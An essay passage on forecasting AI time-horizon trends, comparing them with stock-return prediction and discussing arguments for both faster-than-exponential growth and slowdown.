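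The record is long enough to estimate the past slope but much too short to show how often the slope changes. If the slope has changed once in seven years, and changes occur at random at a constant average rate, the 95% interval for that rate runs from one change every 15 months to one every 280 years or so.

Because stock-market predictors change slowly, the 134 returns provide less evidence than 134 independent observations would, but they do cover several different periods in the economy's history. Data on AI time horizons begin with a system from 2019. Welch and Goyal required twenty years of data before the first forecast, so a test of time horizons under the same rule couldn't start until 2039.

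### A broken trend can bend either way

The stock-market warnings that apply best to AI forecasts are that backtests can benefit from hindsight, baselines can be weak, and relations can change after years of stability. Two other problems with predicting stock returns don't carry over to the long-run AI trend: returns have a low signal-to-noise ratio, and traders tend to erase predictable patterns by trading on them.

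When the book-to-market ratio stopped predicting returns, investors could still use the average premium as their forecast, but an AI trend that breaks has no obvious rate to return to. Its slope could halve or double, so instability alone is no reason to expect slower progress.

Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. The seven-month trend was too low for all four of the steps above. But ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings short.

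In early 2026, Cotra gave a reason on Planned Obsolescence why time horizons might start to grow faster than exponentially. People can divide a month-long software project among several workers, but not a one-hour debugging task. If AI systems could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some of them could split a larger project into tasks of that size and assign them to others. Their time horizon might then jump from weeks to years without a similar jump in the ability of any single system. She doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

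Growth in time horizons could also slow for reasons that have little to do with the pace of AI research. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relation between human time and difficulty for AI will stay the same for longer tasks. Even if AI systems keep improving at the same rate, time horizons will grow quickly from one week to one month if difficulty rises slowly over that range, and stall if it rises steeply.
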